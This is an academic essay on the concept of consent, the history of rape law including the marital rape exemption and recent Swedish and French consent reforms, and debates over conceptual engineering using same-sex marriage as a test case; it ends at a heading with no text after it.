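Philosophers disagree about what consent is and what defeats it. Hodges (2020) sets out the main positions in *Consent and Concepts*. On the *attitudinal* view, consent is a state of mind, anything from desire to grudging acquiescence, and what people say or do is only evidence of it. This view explains why consent matters, because consent ensures that what happens to our bodies is in line with our will. It also explains why deception matters, since a misled patient may want something different from what the surgeon is about to do. Its drawback is that it gives the defence in a rape trial a reason to question the complainant about her desires, clothes and sexual history.

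On the *performative* view, which the philosopher Nathan Brett has defended, consent is an act of giving permission. It resembles a promise, except that a promise creates an obligation and permission removes one. People can give permission or make a promise without words, but not without expressing it in some way. The philosopher Patricia Kazan objected that consent that is faked or given under threat may look exactly like real consent, so we still have to ask about states of mind. Hodges accepts part of this, because we can't tell what a speaker has expressed without knowing, for instance, that she isn't joking or acting in a play. But asking what she expressed is a narrower inquiry than asking what she secretly wanted.

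A third view is that consent requires both willingness and communication. One of Hodges's models comes close to this by making the speaker's intention part of the act, so an apparent agreement fails if the speaker meant something else.

| | State of mind | Communicative act | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing, and says so | Consent | Consent | Consent |
| Willing, but says and does nothing | Consent | No consent | No consent |
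| Privately unwilling, but says yes under no pressure | No consent | Consent | No consent |

In 2025, France adopted a rule that nobody may infer consent from silence alone. Such a rule is compatible with all three views. For example, someone who believes that consent is a state of mind can accept it as a rule about evidence.

Hodges adds that people always consent to one option *rather than* certain others, just as someone who prefers Thai food must prefer it to something. The woman whose blackmailer threatens to reveal her secret may consent to sex rather than exposure, but she doesn't consent to sex rather than being left alone. Two people who disagree about whether she consented can both be right if they have different alternatives in mind.

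### A patient who wanted the operation

Hodges discusses a case, devised by the law professor Vera Bergelson, on which the views differ. Polly hates her nose and wishes that her fiancé Mick, a plastic surgeon, would fix it, but she is too proud to tell anyone. Mick doesn't know about her wish, but he puts her under anaesthesia and operates. Polly consented on the attitudinal view, but not on the performative view or the view that requires both.

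Bergelson judges that Mick is guilty of battery. In a second case, Polly secretly wants to have sex with Mick and pretends to be unconscious, and Mick has sex with her believing she is unaware of it. Bergelson judges that this is not sexual assault, although Polly is again willing and silent. She concludes that the law needs the attitudinal model for some crimes and the performative model for others. Hodges doubts her judgment about the second case and thinks that Mick acts very wrongly in both. Hodges also has a simpler explanation of why the law treats crimes differently. We normally presume that people don't want to be cut with a knife and don't mind someone walking across their land, but these are different presumptions about whether people consent, not different kinds of consent.

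Suppose the nurse and Polly's sister both learn about Polly's secret wish. The sister says Polly consented to the operation, the nurse says she did not, and no further fact about Polly would settle their disagreement.

Gallie would have to stretch his conditions to cover this dispute, since consent isn't an achievement. He could still say that the nurse and the sister have inherited a practice in which willingness and permission usually go together, but rank the two differently. Neither could prove the other wrong, but each should see some merit in the other's reasons. Evnine would probably deny that this is one of Gallie's cases, because nobody is competing to inherit a tradition.

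Dworkin would ask why we get patients' permission before operating on them. If the point is to give people the treatment they want, the sister has a reasonable argument. If the point is to let patients decide when an operation happens and who performs it, the nurse is right, because Mick took that decision away from Polly. The second interpretation fits the practice better, since hospitals ask for permission even when they are almost sure what the patient wants.

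On Plunkett and Sundell's account, the sister may mean willingness by "consent" and the nurse may mean permission. They would both be speaking truly, and they would be negotiating which of the two should excuse a surgeon. Hodges considers a similar position, that there are two kinds of consent, and observes that it doesn't settle the important question of which kind the law should refer to. Hodges argues for permission partly because it has better consequences for survivors of sexual assault, which is a reason to choose that concept but not evidence that people already have it.

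An externalist would say that at least one of the two women is mistaken about what consent is. An externalist who looks to the law for the answer would consult the local law of battery. That might settle whether Mick committed a crime, but the sister could accept the answer and still think the law defines consent wrongly.

If consent is a dual-character concept, the sister might say that Polly never formally consented but truly did. Someone might say the opposite about a person who says yes while privately unwilling, that she consented formally but not truly. The nurse could agree with both judgments and still want Mick struck off. She and the sister would then disagree only about which standard should apply to surgeons.

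### What each answer predicts about a latent variable

These accounts make different predictions about what an observer would find after collecting everybody's verdicts, records and habits.

| Account | What the parties share | What there is to find |
|---|---|---|
| Externalism | A social kind, or a body of law | One hidden target, which many speakers may have wrong |
| Interpretive concepts | A practice | One target, which only argument about the practice can identify |
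| Gallie | An exemplar | A common source and several rankings of its parts, none of them final |
| Metalinguistic negotiation | A word, and a question about how to use it | Two or more targets |
| Dual-character concepts | A word with two criteria | Two targets, possibly within each speaker |

Even if there is one hidden target, the latent that best explains people's verdicts may not match it. Cultural consensus theory would put a mistake that everyone shares into the answer key, as it did with the question about *Spartacus*. If the target is the law, an observer can read the statute but can learn little about its details from most people's verdicts. Redundancy then fails, so the legal rule isn't a natural latent over what ordinary people say.

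These methods also can't find the kind of interpretation Dworkin wanted, though for a different reason. Two observers could make identical predictions about who will call whom married and still defend different interpretations of marriage, because an interpretation also has to justify the practice. The theorems about natural latents cover only what observers need for prediction. If Gallie's account is right, the methods could recover the common source and each side's ranking, much as condensation recovered the rule that the two valleys share and each valley's complete version. They couldn't settle which side is right, and Gallie thought argument couldn't either.

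Metalinguistic negotiation and dual character both predict that one word has two targets, but a researcher would have to test for them differently. If people mean different things by "consent", they should fall into camps, which a consensus model with several answer keys could find. If each person has two criteria, dividing people into camps may reveal nothing. A researcher would have to ask everyone both whether Polly consented and whether she *truly* consented, and see whether the answers differ.

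Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, proposes another way one word could have two meanings. Its core meaning is the least that speakers must share to coordinate their behaviour. It also has a further, "noumenal" meaning, an idea he bases on Putnam's work. An observer might work out the core meaning from how people cooperate, as the rule about land could be worked out from all four elders, but that would not settle whether the nurse or the sister is right about Polly.

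## How have these concepts changed, and what persists through the change?

The nurse and Polly's sister disagree about consent at a single moment, but ideas of consent also change over time. Rape law is a good place to study the change because judges and legislators had to write down which acts counted as rape and why.

### Force and resistance

Early in the seventeenth century, the English judge Edward Coke defined rape as sex with a woman "by force and against her will". The High Court of Australia, in *PGA v The Queen* (2012), recounts how both conditions weakened. By 1957 Australian judges had accepted that a man need use no more force than penetration itself involves, and that "against her will" meant only that the woman did not consent. A man who overpowered a struggling stranger was guilty under either reading, but a man who met no struggle and had no consent was guilty only under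 the later one. The judges of 1957 also made a distinction similar to that of Sommers's participants. A woman's consent was valid only if she knew who the man was and what he was doing, but if she did, it was valid whatever had induced her to agree.

Some American courts required more than the absence of consent to convict a man of rape. In *Brown v. State* (1906), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a woman to resist with every physical means in her power until the act was complete, unless threats, exhaustion or unconsciousness prevented her. The complainant had screamed, told the man to let her go and tried as hard as she could to get away. The judges said that trying to escape did not count as resistance, and they overturned the conviction, partly on that ground and partly because a court officer had put pressure on the jury. They also distinguished the ordinary sense of "against her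 will", which a lawyer might use to ask whether she was unwilling, from its sense in the statute. The statutory sense required that the man had overcome the utmost resistance she was capable of, so even complete unwillingness was not enough.

Other courts set different standards for resistance. In Minnesota, the court in *State v. Cowing* found that earlier decisions disagreed about how much resistance a woman had to offer. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (1918) itself admitted that *Brown* gave the impression of requiring almost superhuman resistance. By then, a decision after *Brown* had kept the requirement of utmost resistance but made it relative, so women had to offer less resistance to meet it.

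A statute's wording can also differ from how prosecutors apply it. In *M.C. v. Bulgaria* (2003), a European Court of Human Rights case, the applicant complained that Bulgarian authorities prosecuted rape only when there was evidence of significant physical resistance. The Court noted that the Bulgarian code did not mention resistance, so someone who read only the code would not have learned of the alleged practice.

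### The wife who could not refuse

Matthew Hale, an English chief justice in the 1670s, wrote that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, because in marrying him she had given herself in a way she could not retract. Consent was still part of Hale's idea of rape, but he counted the wedding as a wife's consent to all later sex with her husband. A medieval writer had presumed that a woman living with a man outside marriage was willing, but Hale rejected this because she might give up that way of life. A husband could still be guilty of rape if he helped another man to rape his wife, as Lord Audley was in 1631.

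Hale's book appeared in 1736, long after his death, and textbooks repeated the rule for generations. According to the House of Lords in *R v R* (1991), no reported case examined it for more than 150 years. In 1984 the statutes of more than 40 American states still contained some form of the marital rape exemption. A husband challenged New York's version in the state's Court of Appeals in *People v. Liberta* (1984). He was living apart from his wife under a court order, so the statute already treated him as unmarried and left him open to prosecution. The court also struck down the exemption for first-degree rape because it found no rational basis for it, as a later New York judgment, *People v Alexis*, explains.

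The English case also began with a separation. A wife had gone to live with her parents, and her husband broke into their house and tried to force her to have sex. The trial judge kept Hale's presumption but ruled that she had withdrawn her consent by leaving. That reasoning would not have protected a wife who still lived with her husband. The House of Lords rejected the presumption, reasoning that marriage had become a partnership of equals. The case summary *H has no right to sexual intercourse with W* records that the judges also held that the word "unlawful" in the statutory definition of rape no longer added anything. The ruling gave wives the same protection as other women. It did not change the verdict on any attack by a stranger or the wording of the statute.

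It is harder to say when the exemption ended. In 2010 South Australian prosecutors charged a man with raping his wife in March and April 1963, while they were living together. He argued that the exemption had protected him then. In 2012 five of the seven judges of the High Court of Australia disagreed. They reasoned that Hale's rule had depended on an older law of marriage and became a fiction once that basis was gone. If the exemption had ever been part of Australian common law, they concluded, it had ceased to be so by 1935. They said that this did not retrospectively change any settled rule. Yet a judge in the court below had taken the opposite view of the law in 1963, and textbooks of the 1920s and 1930s still repeated Hale's proposition, though with some hedging. So even someone with every document from 1963 could not have determined from them how the court would rule.

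### From force to absence of consent

Sweden's earlier law defined rape by violence, the threat of a crime, or the exploitation of a state such as sleep, serious fear or intoxication (Council of Europe, *Chapter 6 of the Swedish Penal Code*). Since 1 July 2018, rape has meant intercourse, or a comparably serious sexual act, with someone who is not participating freely. The Swedish Prosecution Authority's *Sexual offences* explains that what counted as rape under the earlier law still does. The reform added cases in which the other person did not take part freely but prosecutors could prove neither force nor exploitation. It also created the offence of negligent rape. In a follow-up for Sweden's crime prevention council, Holmberg (2025) describes this offence as covering someone who did not know the other person was unwilling but realised, or should have realised, that they might be.

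Under a strict rule of *affirmative consent*, sex is lawful only if each person has communicated agreement. The Swedish law is less strict, according to the BBC's *Sweden approves new law recognising sex without consent as rape*. The test is whether a person was willing, and courts give special weight to whether they expressed this, in words or otherwise.

The Library of Congress's *Sweden* (2019) describes the Supreme Court's first ruling on the new law, from 11 July 2019. A man spent the night with a woman he had known only through social media. She had written to him beforehand that she did not want sex, and she lay passive throughout the sexual acts. The judges held that sharing a bed in underwear was not consent and that she had no duty to object. They did not entirely rule out that passivity could indicate willingness in other cases. Lower courts had convicted the man of rape, but the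 Supreme Court convicted him of negligent rape instead because it found that he knew she might be unwilling but was not indifferent to whether she was.

The reform probably accounts for less of the later rise in convictions than headlines suggested. The official review, Holmberg and Lewenhagen's *The new consent law in practice* (2020), found that rape convictions rose from 190 in 2017 to 333 in 2019, according to The News International's *Sweden sees surge in rape convictions after 'consent' law*. Prosecutors had brought 76 cases they would not have brought under the old law, and half ended in conviction. Even if all 38 of those convictions fell in 2019, they would make up about a quarter of the increase. The Local's *How Sweden's new consent law led to a 75% rise* counts all 76 as convictions, which would raise the share to about half. Reported rapes also rose by 21% over those two years,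 continuing a trend that began before the reform.

The European Commission proposed an EU-wide, consent-based definition of rape in March 2022, but the directive that passed in May 2024 left it out. The proposal revived the argument in France over the country's 1980 definition, which did not mention consent. In *visant à modifier la définition pénale du viol et des agressions sexuelles*, a report to the National Assembly, Garin and Riotton (2025) argued that leaving the word out had failed to shield victims, since investigators still questioned victims' behaviour and too often took a lack of reaction as consent.

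The final text, which the Sénat adopted on 29 October 2025, kept violence, constraint, threat and surprise, "whatever their nature", as circumstances that rule out consent, so the old grounds for conviction survive. It also bars inferring consent solely from silence or a lack of reaction. Garin and Riotton said that their bill clarified the elements of the crime without changing them, and that it created no duty to obtain consent in any set way. If they are right, the verdicts most likely to change are those about victims who froze, since they thought existing case law did not deal with such victims adequately. French lawmakers had already widened the definition of rape in 2018 to include forcing someone to penetrate the attacker (Mocaër, 2025, *L'ajout du consentement dans la définition du viol*).

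### Four ways to reach a new verdict

The verdict on a kind of case can be new for several reasons, which have different consequences for the verdicts that came before.

| What changes | Example | What happens to earlier verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| New cases arise | A lie about a vasectomy | They stand, because nobody had judged such a case |
| Beliefs about old cases | Judges learn that victims often do not resist | Some turn out to rest on a mistake of fact |
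| Officials redefine the concept | Sweden in 2018 | They stand for acts before the date of the reform |
| Use drifts gradually | "Utmost resistance" in Wisconsin | No particular date separates them from the new ones |

The judges in *Brown* relied partly on medical writers who thought a woman's means of resistance were almost impossible to overcome, and they found it hard to believe that a determined woman would leave no mark on her attacker. In the LSE's extract from *M.C. v Bulgaria*, the European judges observed that victims often don't physically resist, for psychological reasons or because they fear violence. As with the neighbours and Maria's bicycle, two judges who held these different beliefs could share the same concept of unwillingness but reach opposite verdicts about a woman who lay still.

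The end of the marital exemption fits no single row. The House of Lords explained its decision by citing changes that had already happened in marriage, which resembles drift. But the ruling was also authoritative and precisely dated, like an official redefinition, and it convicted a man for what he had done two years earlier. A learner has to know which kind of change took place, because it should discard some old verdicts after a factual correction but keep them and note their dates after a redefinition.

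### When blue dots become rare

People's concepts can shift within an hour. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some of the students. In the last 200 trials, those students called some dots blue that they had not called blue at the start, while the others judged dots the same way throughout. The analysis covered only 21 people, but the effect appeared again in four further experiments with dots. It persisted even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer, or instructed or paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, participants' concept of blue narrowed.

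Two more experiments tested more complex concepts. In one, participants judged 800 computer-generated faces and, as threatening faces became rare, began to see milder ones as threatening. In the other, participants reviewed 240 research proposals, and unethical ones became rarer after the first 96. Participants then rejected more of the ethically ambiguous proposals than they had at the start.

These experiments are weak evidence that rape law changed because violent rape became rarer and lawyers began to notice milder cases. The participants had no reason to move the boundary and tried but failed to hold it still, whereas judges and legislators argued for moving it. The reverse experiment would also suggest that lawmakers would restore the marital exemption if violent attacks became more common, and there is no sign that they would. The results are more worrying for anyone who collects judgments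 as data, because people who label thousands of examples may finish with a different concept from the one they started with, and telling them to be consistent will not prevent it.

Linguists look for slower drift in large collections of dated text. One common approach is to describe a word by the words that appear near it in each decade, then measure how much those nearby words change. This method can miss a real change in a concept, because Hale and the House of Lords both wrote about consent, husbands, wives and intercourse but reached opposite conclusions. It can also detect a change that has not happened, since a famous trial alters what people write about rape even if nobody changes their view of what counts as rape.

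Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a mechanism for how the boundaries between concepts move. When two concepts could each cover a new or disputed piece of experience, the one that allows the shorter description absorbs it. Over time, concepts grow, shrink, split or merge through this process, as when astronomers merged the morning star with the evening star. A wife's refusal of sex moved from the law of marriage to the law of rape, but the reason the House of Lords gave was the equality of husband and wife, not a shorter description. A measure of description length would have to capture that reason, and Hu's ideal measure cannot be computed exactly.

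### A latent variable over time

Wentworth and Lorell give an example of persistence through change, which they call *timescale separation*. A system changes in steps, with each state depending only on the one before. Over T steps, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same, while the rest is scrambled so thoroughly that its final value gives no information about its initial value. The conserved component is redundant because it can be determined from either the first state or the last. It also mediates between them, because once it is known, the first state gives no further information about the last. The conserved component is therefore approximately a natural latent over the two states.

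Real rules may fall between conserved and scrambled. Suppose a country's rule about husbands is equally likely to start as yes or no, and has a 1% chance of switching each year. An observer compares the law at the start and end of a period and must decide whether to include the rule in the latent. Including it causes a redundancy error, because the later law does not fully reveal the earlier rule. Leaving it out causes a mediation error, because the earlier and later rules are still correlated.

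| Length of period | Chance that the rule differs at the end | Error if included (bits) | Error if left out (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 10 years | 9% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 50 years | 32% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 200 years | 49% | 1.00 | below 0.001 |

The rule is clearly part of the concept over one year and clearly not over 200 years. At ten years, either including or excluding it gives an error of about half a bit, and there is no good natural latent. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021) similarly says that which variables count as slow in a learning system depends on how long one observes it, and that variables move from one class to another as the period grows.

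In English law, almost everything about consent stays the same from one year to the next. Someone comparing 1736 with 1886 would have counted the marital exemption among the things that persist, since textbooks at both dates stated it. Someone comparing 1736 with 1991 would not. In both 1736 and 1991, a man who violently forces himself on a resisting stranger commits rape, and an act to which a woman has really consented is not rape. But Hale thought a wife consented once, to everything, and for good, whereas in the French law of 2025 consent is specific and revocable. Both ideas of consent are used to separate lawful sex from rape, but they differ on how a person gives or withdraws it.

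Over longer periods and across countries, even that job is hard to find in the texts. Coke paired the woman's will with force, and the French definition did not include the word "consent" for 45 years. The surviving component may then be little more than a set of clear cases. The mathematics does not address whether that is enough to make it the same concept throughout, which is a question about topic continuity.

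The model also makes the observer's task easier than it is in practice, because it assumes known chances of change, whereas each country's law has only one history from which to estimate them. Comparing countries would help more if lawyers didn't copy each other. Scotland's exemption probably came from Hale, and the House of Lords drew on a Scottish judgment of 1989 when it rejected the English exemption. Legal rules also don't usually switch back and forth like the one in the table. Courts rarely restore an exemption they have abolished, so the things that change need not all become unpredictable over a long period.

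### Reading several decades at once

A system trained on text from several decades learns from all these stages at once. Suppose 40% of the passages about husbands reflect Hale's rule and 60% reflect its abolition. A system that ignored dates might average them, as with the widow who was "probably" married, and learn that a husband who forces his wife to have sex is "60% likely" to have committed rape. How one divides the passages matters here, as it did with the four elders. Two halves of the text from a single year share that year's whole version of consent, while the earliest and latest texts share only the parts of the concept that lasted.

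Dates on the passages would help, but they wouldn't be enough. A learner would also need to know the country, because the marital rape exemption ended at different times in different places. A text may also be newer than the rule it describes. Hale's sentence about wives appears in full in the 1991 judgment that rejected it and again in the Australian judgment of 2012, so a system that counted mentions would find plenty of recent evidence for the old rule. The 2012 judgment is also the authoritative source on whether a South Australian husband could commit rape against his wife in 1963.

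## Can a concept be deliberately improved without changing the subject?

In 1991 the House of Lords treated the end of the marital rape exemption as the law catching up with a change that had already happened in marriage. Some philosophers think people should also deliberately revise inherited concepts that serve them badly. They call this *conceptual engineering*, or *amelioration* when the aim is to make a concept better at some job. Sally Haslanger's work on gender and race is the best-known example, and the admission of same-sex couples to marriage is a common test case.

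### Asking what a concept is for

The traditional way to analyse a concept is to propose a definition and check it against people's judgments. Haslanger starts by asking what the purpose of having the concept is, and then which content would serve that purpose best. By "content" she means what the concept applies to, so the content of "marriage" is the dividing line between couples who count as married and everyone else, including merely possible couples. Pinder (2022) explains in *Is Haslanger's ameliorative project a successful conceptual engineering project?* that Haslanger pays attention to ordinary usage but doesn't let it overrule the purpose.

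Haslanger distinguishes three concepts that a person may connect with the same word. The *manifest* concept is the one people take themselves to be applying, and the *operative* concept is the one that best captures the distinctions they draw in practice. For example, a clerk might sincerely say that marriage is for couples who can have children together, yet issue licences every week to couples in their seventies. His manifest concept excludes these couples, but his operative concept includes them. The *target* concept is the one he should use, given his purposes and the facts, and it may differ from both.

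There are two ways to get closer to the target. In *epistemic* amelioration, people better understand something they were already talking about, for instance by learning that poverty takes different forms in old age and in childhood. In *semantic* amelioration, they change what the concept applies to. Haslanger's modest example is "lunch", which once meant a light meal at any hour but now means one around midday, so someone invited to lunch now also knows roughly when to arrive.

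### Marriage by the method

For centuries in the West, the concept of marriage covered only couples of one man and one woman. It now also covers same-sex couples in countries that let them marry. On Haslanger's account, marriage regulates sexual intimacy, gives people a private space to have and raise children, and creates basic economic units. She suggests that including same-sex couples allows a society to manage intimacy and childrearing better, because they also live together and raise children.

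Campaigners have also claimed other purposes for widening the concept of marriage. Pollock (2019), in *Conceptual Engineering and Semantic Deference*, lists the legal and economic benefits of marriage, and an end to the message that only heterosexual families deserve the state's protection. The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun argued that exclusion from marriage helps to mark lesbians and gay men as defective citizens. She rejected the argument for same-sex marriage that it would weaken the traditional roles of husband and wife, partly because that argument treats the injustice as inequality between men and women. Some people who favour the wider concept would still like the state to stop marrying anyone.

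Defenders of the older definition of marriage started from a different purpose, binding children to their biological parents, which Michigan's lawyer gave in *Obergefell*. On this view, the state isn't judging how much two women love each other when it refuses them a licence, because it doesn't issue licences on the basis of love. It refuses because they can't conceive a child who is biologically related to both of them, as a man and a woman often can.

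As some of the justices pointed out, Michigan's purpose doesn't quite match its definition, because the purpose leaves out couples who can't have children and the definition includes them. A defender could reply that "one man and one woman" is a workable approximation, because no official wants to ask applicants about their fertility. But Haslanger's purpose doesn't quite match the newer definition either. Three adults can share a home and raise children, and the aim of managing intimacy and childrearing doesn't limit a marriage to two people. In both cases the purpose narrows the possible definitions, and something else, such as habit or administrative convenience, settles the rest of the definition.

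A concept's purpose can also differ from its effects. Haslanger cites the economic historian Claudia Goldin's work on the United States between 1870 and 1922, when most white women in paid work were single and expected to leave once they married. They had little reason to acquire skills that would pay off over a lifetime, and employers gave the jobs that rewarded such skills to men. So marriage helped keep men and women in separate kinds of work, though nobody would offer that as a reason for having the concept. We therefore have to describe everything marriage does before we make a moral judgment about which of its effects are worth keeping, and the description can't replace that judgment.

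### Strawson's charge

The main philosophical objection to deliberately improving concepts goes back to P. F. Strawson's criticism of Rudolf Carnap. Carnap recommended *explication*, replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one that works better in a theory. His classic example replaces a concept of fish that includes whales with one that excludes them. Strawson thought this didn't help someone puzzled by the everyday concept. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart (quoted in Mamin, *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*).

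Herman Cappelen extended the charge of changing the subject to every proposal that changes what a word applies to. In his argument, as McPherson and Plunkett (2021) report it in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, people ask a question using a word with a certain content, and a reformer then gives the word a new content and answers the question in the new sense. The answer may be true, but it answers a new question, and it looks like an answer to the old one only because both use the same word.

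Suppose someone asked in 1990 whether two women could marry, and a reformer answered that they could if "marry" covered couples like them. By Strawson's standard, the reformer has not answered the question. The American politician Rick Santorum, whom Mamin quotes, made much the same complaint when he compared redefining marriage to calling a tree a car. He said that using the word that way doesn't change what marriage essentially is.

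Changing the subject is often harmless. Zoologists lost nothing when they stopped using a category that grouped whales with herring. It matters for marriage because campaigners said the state was wrongly excluding same-sex couples from marriage, an existing institution that other couples enjoyed. If the reform replaced the concept of that institution with a different one, same-sex couples did not gain entry to the institution that had excluded them.

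### Keeping the function

Haslanger replies that a concept can change its content and remain the same concept. Scientists have set the length of the metre at least six times since 1798, each time looking for a more stable or more precise standard. Some adjustments were tiny, but they changed which lengths count as a metre, and it would be odd to say that each one replaced the metre with something else. She admits that the comparison is limited, because the people who defined the metre knew what they wanted it for, whereas nobody designed marriage.

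For concepts without a designer, Haslanger looks at the role each plays in a larger system. Bees, for example, are pollinators in the system that produces crops and honey-makers in the one that produces honey. Marriage has a role in social life, law and religion, and for a long time largely the same couples counted as married in all three. Then same-sex couples began to live as married, and their communities treated them as married, before any law did. As more people recognised these social marriages, pressure grew for legal and religious recognition. Haslanger thinks we can call this one concept throughout, because the wider set of couples now has the role in the social system that the narrower set had before. She tells this story to show that such a change is coherent, without insisting that it happened exactly this way.

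*How Not to Not Change the Subject* argues that Haslanger's own account implies that the function of the concept of marriage changed. Suppose its function is to pick out a certain close relationship between two people. Same-sex couples had such relationships long before *Obergefell* opened marriage to them throughout the United States in 2015. If a concept applies to whatever can fulfil its function, the concept of marriage applied to them all along, and it was never true that they couldn't marry. But before the ruling, they couldn't marry in much of the country. The function must therefore have been different then, and if concepts with different functions are different concepts, the ruling replaced one concept with another.

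The assumption that a concept applies to whatever can fulfil its function is doubtful. Haslanger expects concepts to fulfil their functions imperfectly. For example, a metal bar was a poor way to give everyone the same unit of length because few people could consult it, and that was a reason to change the standard. *How Not to Not Change the Subject* considers this reply and asks why the old content of "marriage" would have excluded same-sex couples if the function didn't require it. Haslanger can answer that people originally fixed what "marriage" applied to by pointing to couples of a man and a woman, and that this starting point could have suited the function badly.

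The objection is stronger against Haslanger's claim that the older practice of marriage also functioned to marginalise same-sex couples. That function has weakened or disappeared, so at least one function of marriage has changed, and she needs some way to say which functions have to survive.

Amie Thomasson compares concepts to tools, which can be used for things they aren't for, as when someone opens a paint tin with a screwdriver. A concept's *proper* function is what it enables people to do that they couldn't do as well without it, and this helps explain why a culture has kept the concept. *How Not to Not Change the Subject* uses this idea to repair Haslanger's account. On the repaired account, the proper function of the concept of marriage was to pick out a certain relationship between two people, and that function survived the ruling. Excluding same-sex couples was an accidental function,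 which the concept lost.

This repair makes a concept's continuity depend on its history, and that history may not show continuity. *Realism and Social Kinds in Conceptual Amelioration* (Mamin, 2024) draws on the historian Stephanie Coontz, according to whom marriage before the nineteenth century was largely a matter of political and economic dealings between families, and marrying for love was a radical idea. If those dealings explain why people kept the concept, its proper function was already fading before anyone proposed same-sex marriage. A defender of the older definition could say instead that cultures kept marriage because it tied children to their parents. The more loosely one describes the function, the easier it is to show that it survived. For example, "organises households" covers nearly every version of marriage, but also leases and adoption.

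A revised concept may serve the same function as the old one and still change the subject. Jennifer Nado, whose view Mamin discusses, gives the example of chemists replacing phlogiston with oxygen. Both concepts were used to explain combustion, but nobody thinks the earlier chemists were describing oxygen. Nado is content with that kind of continuity, but the campaigners needed a stronger kind.

### Keeping the referent

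Mamin tries to supply it by looking at what successive concepts refer to. He thinks of concepts as ways of thinking, so to him every amelioration replaces one concept with another, but two different ways of thinking can still be about the same thing. He borrows an account of scientific change from the philosopher Andreas Bartels, in which a chain of meanings connects an old theory's concept to its successor. Newton's concept of mass applied only to material bodies, while Einstein's also applies to black holes. But in the cases Newton's concept was made for, the two give nearly the same results, so physicists can say that Newton was already referring to mass and got a good deal right about it. As far as anyone can now tell, he was referring to whatever our best current concept picks out.

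The account implies that people who talked about marriage in 1950 were referring to something that included same-sex couples, and were wrong to leave them out. The parallel claim about rape is attractive because many people want to hold that a husband who forced his wife to have sex in 1850 raped her, whatever the law called it. That view makes sense if "rape" referred to the same thing then as it does now.

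For marriage, Mamin concedes that the account works only if our concepts of marriage can be right or wrong, and he invites sceptical readers to choose another example. Thomasson's argument that a community can't be wholly mistaken about its own marriages is a reason to be sceptical. Mamin's later paper suggests what the common referent might be. Nineteenth-century writers praised an ideal of marriage as an exclusive bond of love, as Dora Greenwell did in an 1863 poem about "two birds within one nest". They probably had only men and women in mind, but the ideal doesn't require that. Once such an ideal exists, it is part of the social world, and later concepts of marriage can fit it well or badly.

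This gives reformers a fact they could have been right about. But the social world also contained alliances between families, and households organised around the children of two spouses. Mamin accepts that his view makes room for both sides, and that part of the dispute may be over which of several existing kinds "marriage" should represent. He also accepts that one can't use his theory to identify the common referent without first taking a side. Someone who thinks the older definition was correct can use the same chain to conclude that we now refer to unions of a man and a woman and mistakenly include others. So the account explains how the subject could have stayed the same, but moral and political argument has to determine what the subject was.

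### A standard that depends on the conversation

McPherson and Plunkett doubt that "the same topic" needs to mean one thing. They treat "topic continuity" as a term that itself needs improving, and ask what meaning would be most useful. They argue that revising a word can disrupt communication, representation or inference, and that people may reasonably care about some of these disruptions more than others. On their view, the interests of the people in the conversation determine how much each disruption matters and how much continuity is enough.

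The table applies their list to marriage.

| What might carry over | What happened when the law admitted same-sex couples |
|---|---|
| Direct communication | "They got married" still makes sense, but no longer tells the listener the spouses' sexes |
| Avoiding verbal disputes | While both senses are in use, people can talk past each other about how many couples are married |
| Reporting what others think | "My grandfather thought marriage was for a man and a woman" is still a natural report |
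| What the word applies to | More couples than before |
| What mattered in its earlier use | Kept if that was commitment, and arguably lost if it was biological parenthood |
| Habits of inference | "Married, so entitled to inherit" survives, but "she's married, so she has a husband" doesn't |

A pensions office deciding who should receive a survivor's benefit can say that the topic is the same. A demographer using marriage records to estimate births may have to say that it has changed, and will want to separate figures from before the reform from those after it. On this view, the office and the demographer don't contradict each other.

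McPherson and Plunkett add that people may want things other than continuity from a proposal. People who reclaim a slur, for example, may be glad to break with its old meaning. McPherson and Plunkett's account works best when the people talking want roughly the same thing from the word. In the public argument over marriage, the two sides wanted different things. The account can explain why one side saw an extension and the other a replacement, but it gives neither side a reason to adopt the other's standard.

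### Who controls what a word means?

Cappelen's second objection would apply even if everyone agreed on what counts as the same topic. A word's meaning depends on patterns of use, on experts, and on how people used the word in the past. Nobody knows exactly how these combine or can change the past, so a philosopher who announces a better meaning for "marriage" can't give the word that meaning.

Haslanger agrees that nobody controls the process. She says that philosophers don't change ordinary meanings by publishing proposals, and that social movements, new laws and investment do far more. But people can still influence the process by treating new cases as central examples, as friends did when they called same-sex couples married. *Conceptual economics Contra conceptual engineering* (2026) goes further and rejects the engineering picture altogether. It argues that people sustain concepts by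 continually using, disputing and policing them, so nobody can redesign a concept from outside, and anyone who wants to improve one has to take part in those activities.

Legislatures have more control over what a word means in law than Cappelen's argument suggests. They can change what "marriage" means in their statutes from a given date, as Canada's did. Ordinary thought changes more slowly, and the change is harder to verify. Mamin describes a conservative who accepts that a same-sex couple is legally married but denies that they are *truly* married. The law has changed this person's vocabulary but not their way of thinking. Pollock argues that a reform aimed at equality succeeds only if it gives people a moral reason to use the new concept, and that even sincere use isn't enough. Someone who calls two men married only because that is how people talk now would go back to the old usage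 if everyone else did.

Whether Haslanger's own project succeeded depends on its aim. She defined a woman, roughly, as someone whom society systematically subordinates, and marks out for that treatment by real or imagined bodily features that suggest a female role in reproduction. Pinder considers two common readings of this definition. If she wanted to change how people in general use "woman", she has failed, because most people can easily imagine a future in which women are no longer oppressed for their perceived sex, which the new definition makes a contradiction. If she wanted to reveal what the word already meant, she may be right, but then she was describing a concept rather than engineering one.

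Pinder defends a third reading, which he calls terminological, and argues that on this reading the project is conceptual engineering and has succeeded. In his sense, even introducing a technical term for a few sentences of argument counts as conceptual engineering. Each project has its own conditions of success, so a definition can succeed without changing how the public talks. The reform of marriage was more ambitious, since a definition used only in seminars would not have entitled anyone to a pension.

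### Should anyone try?

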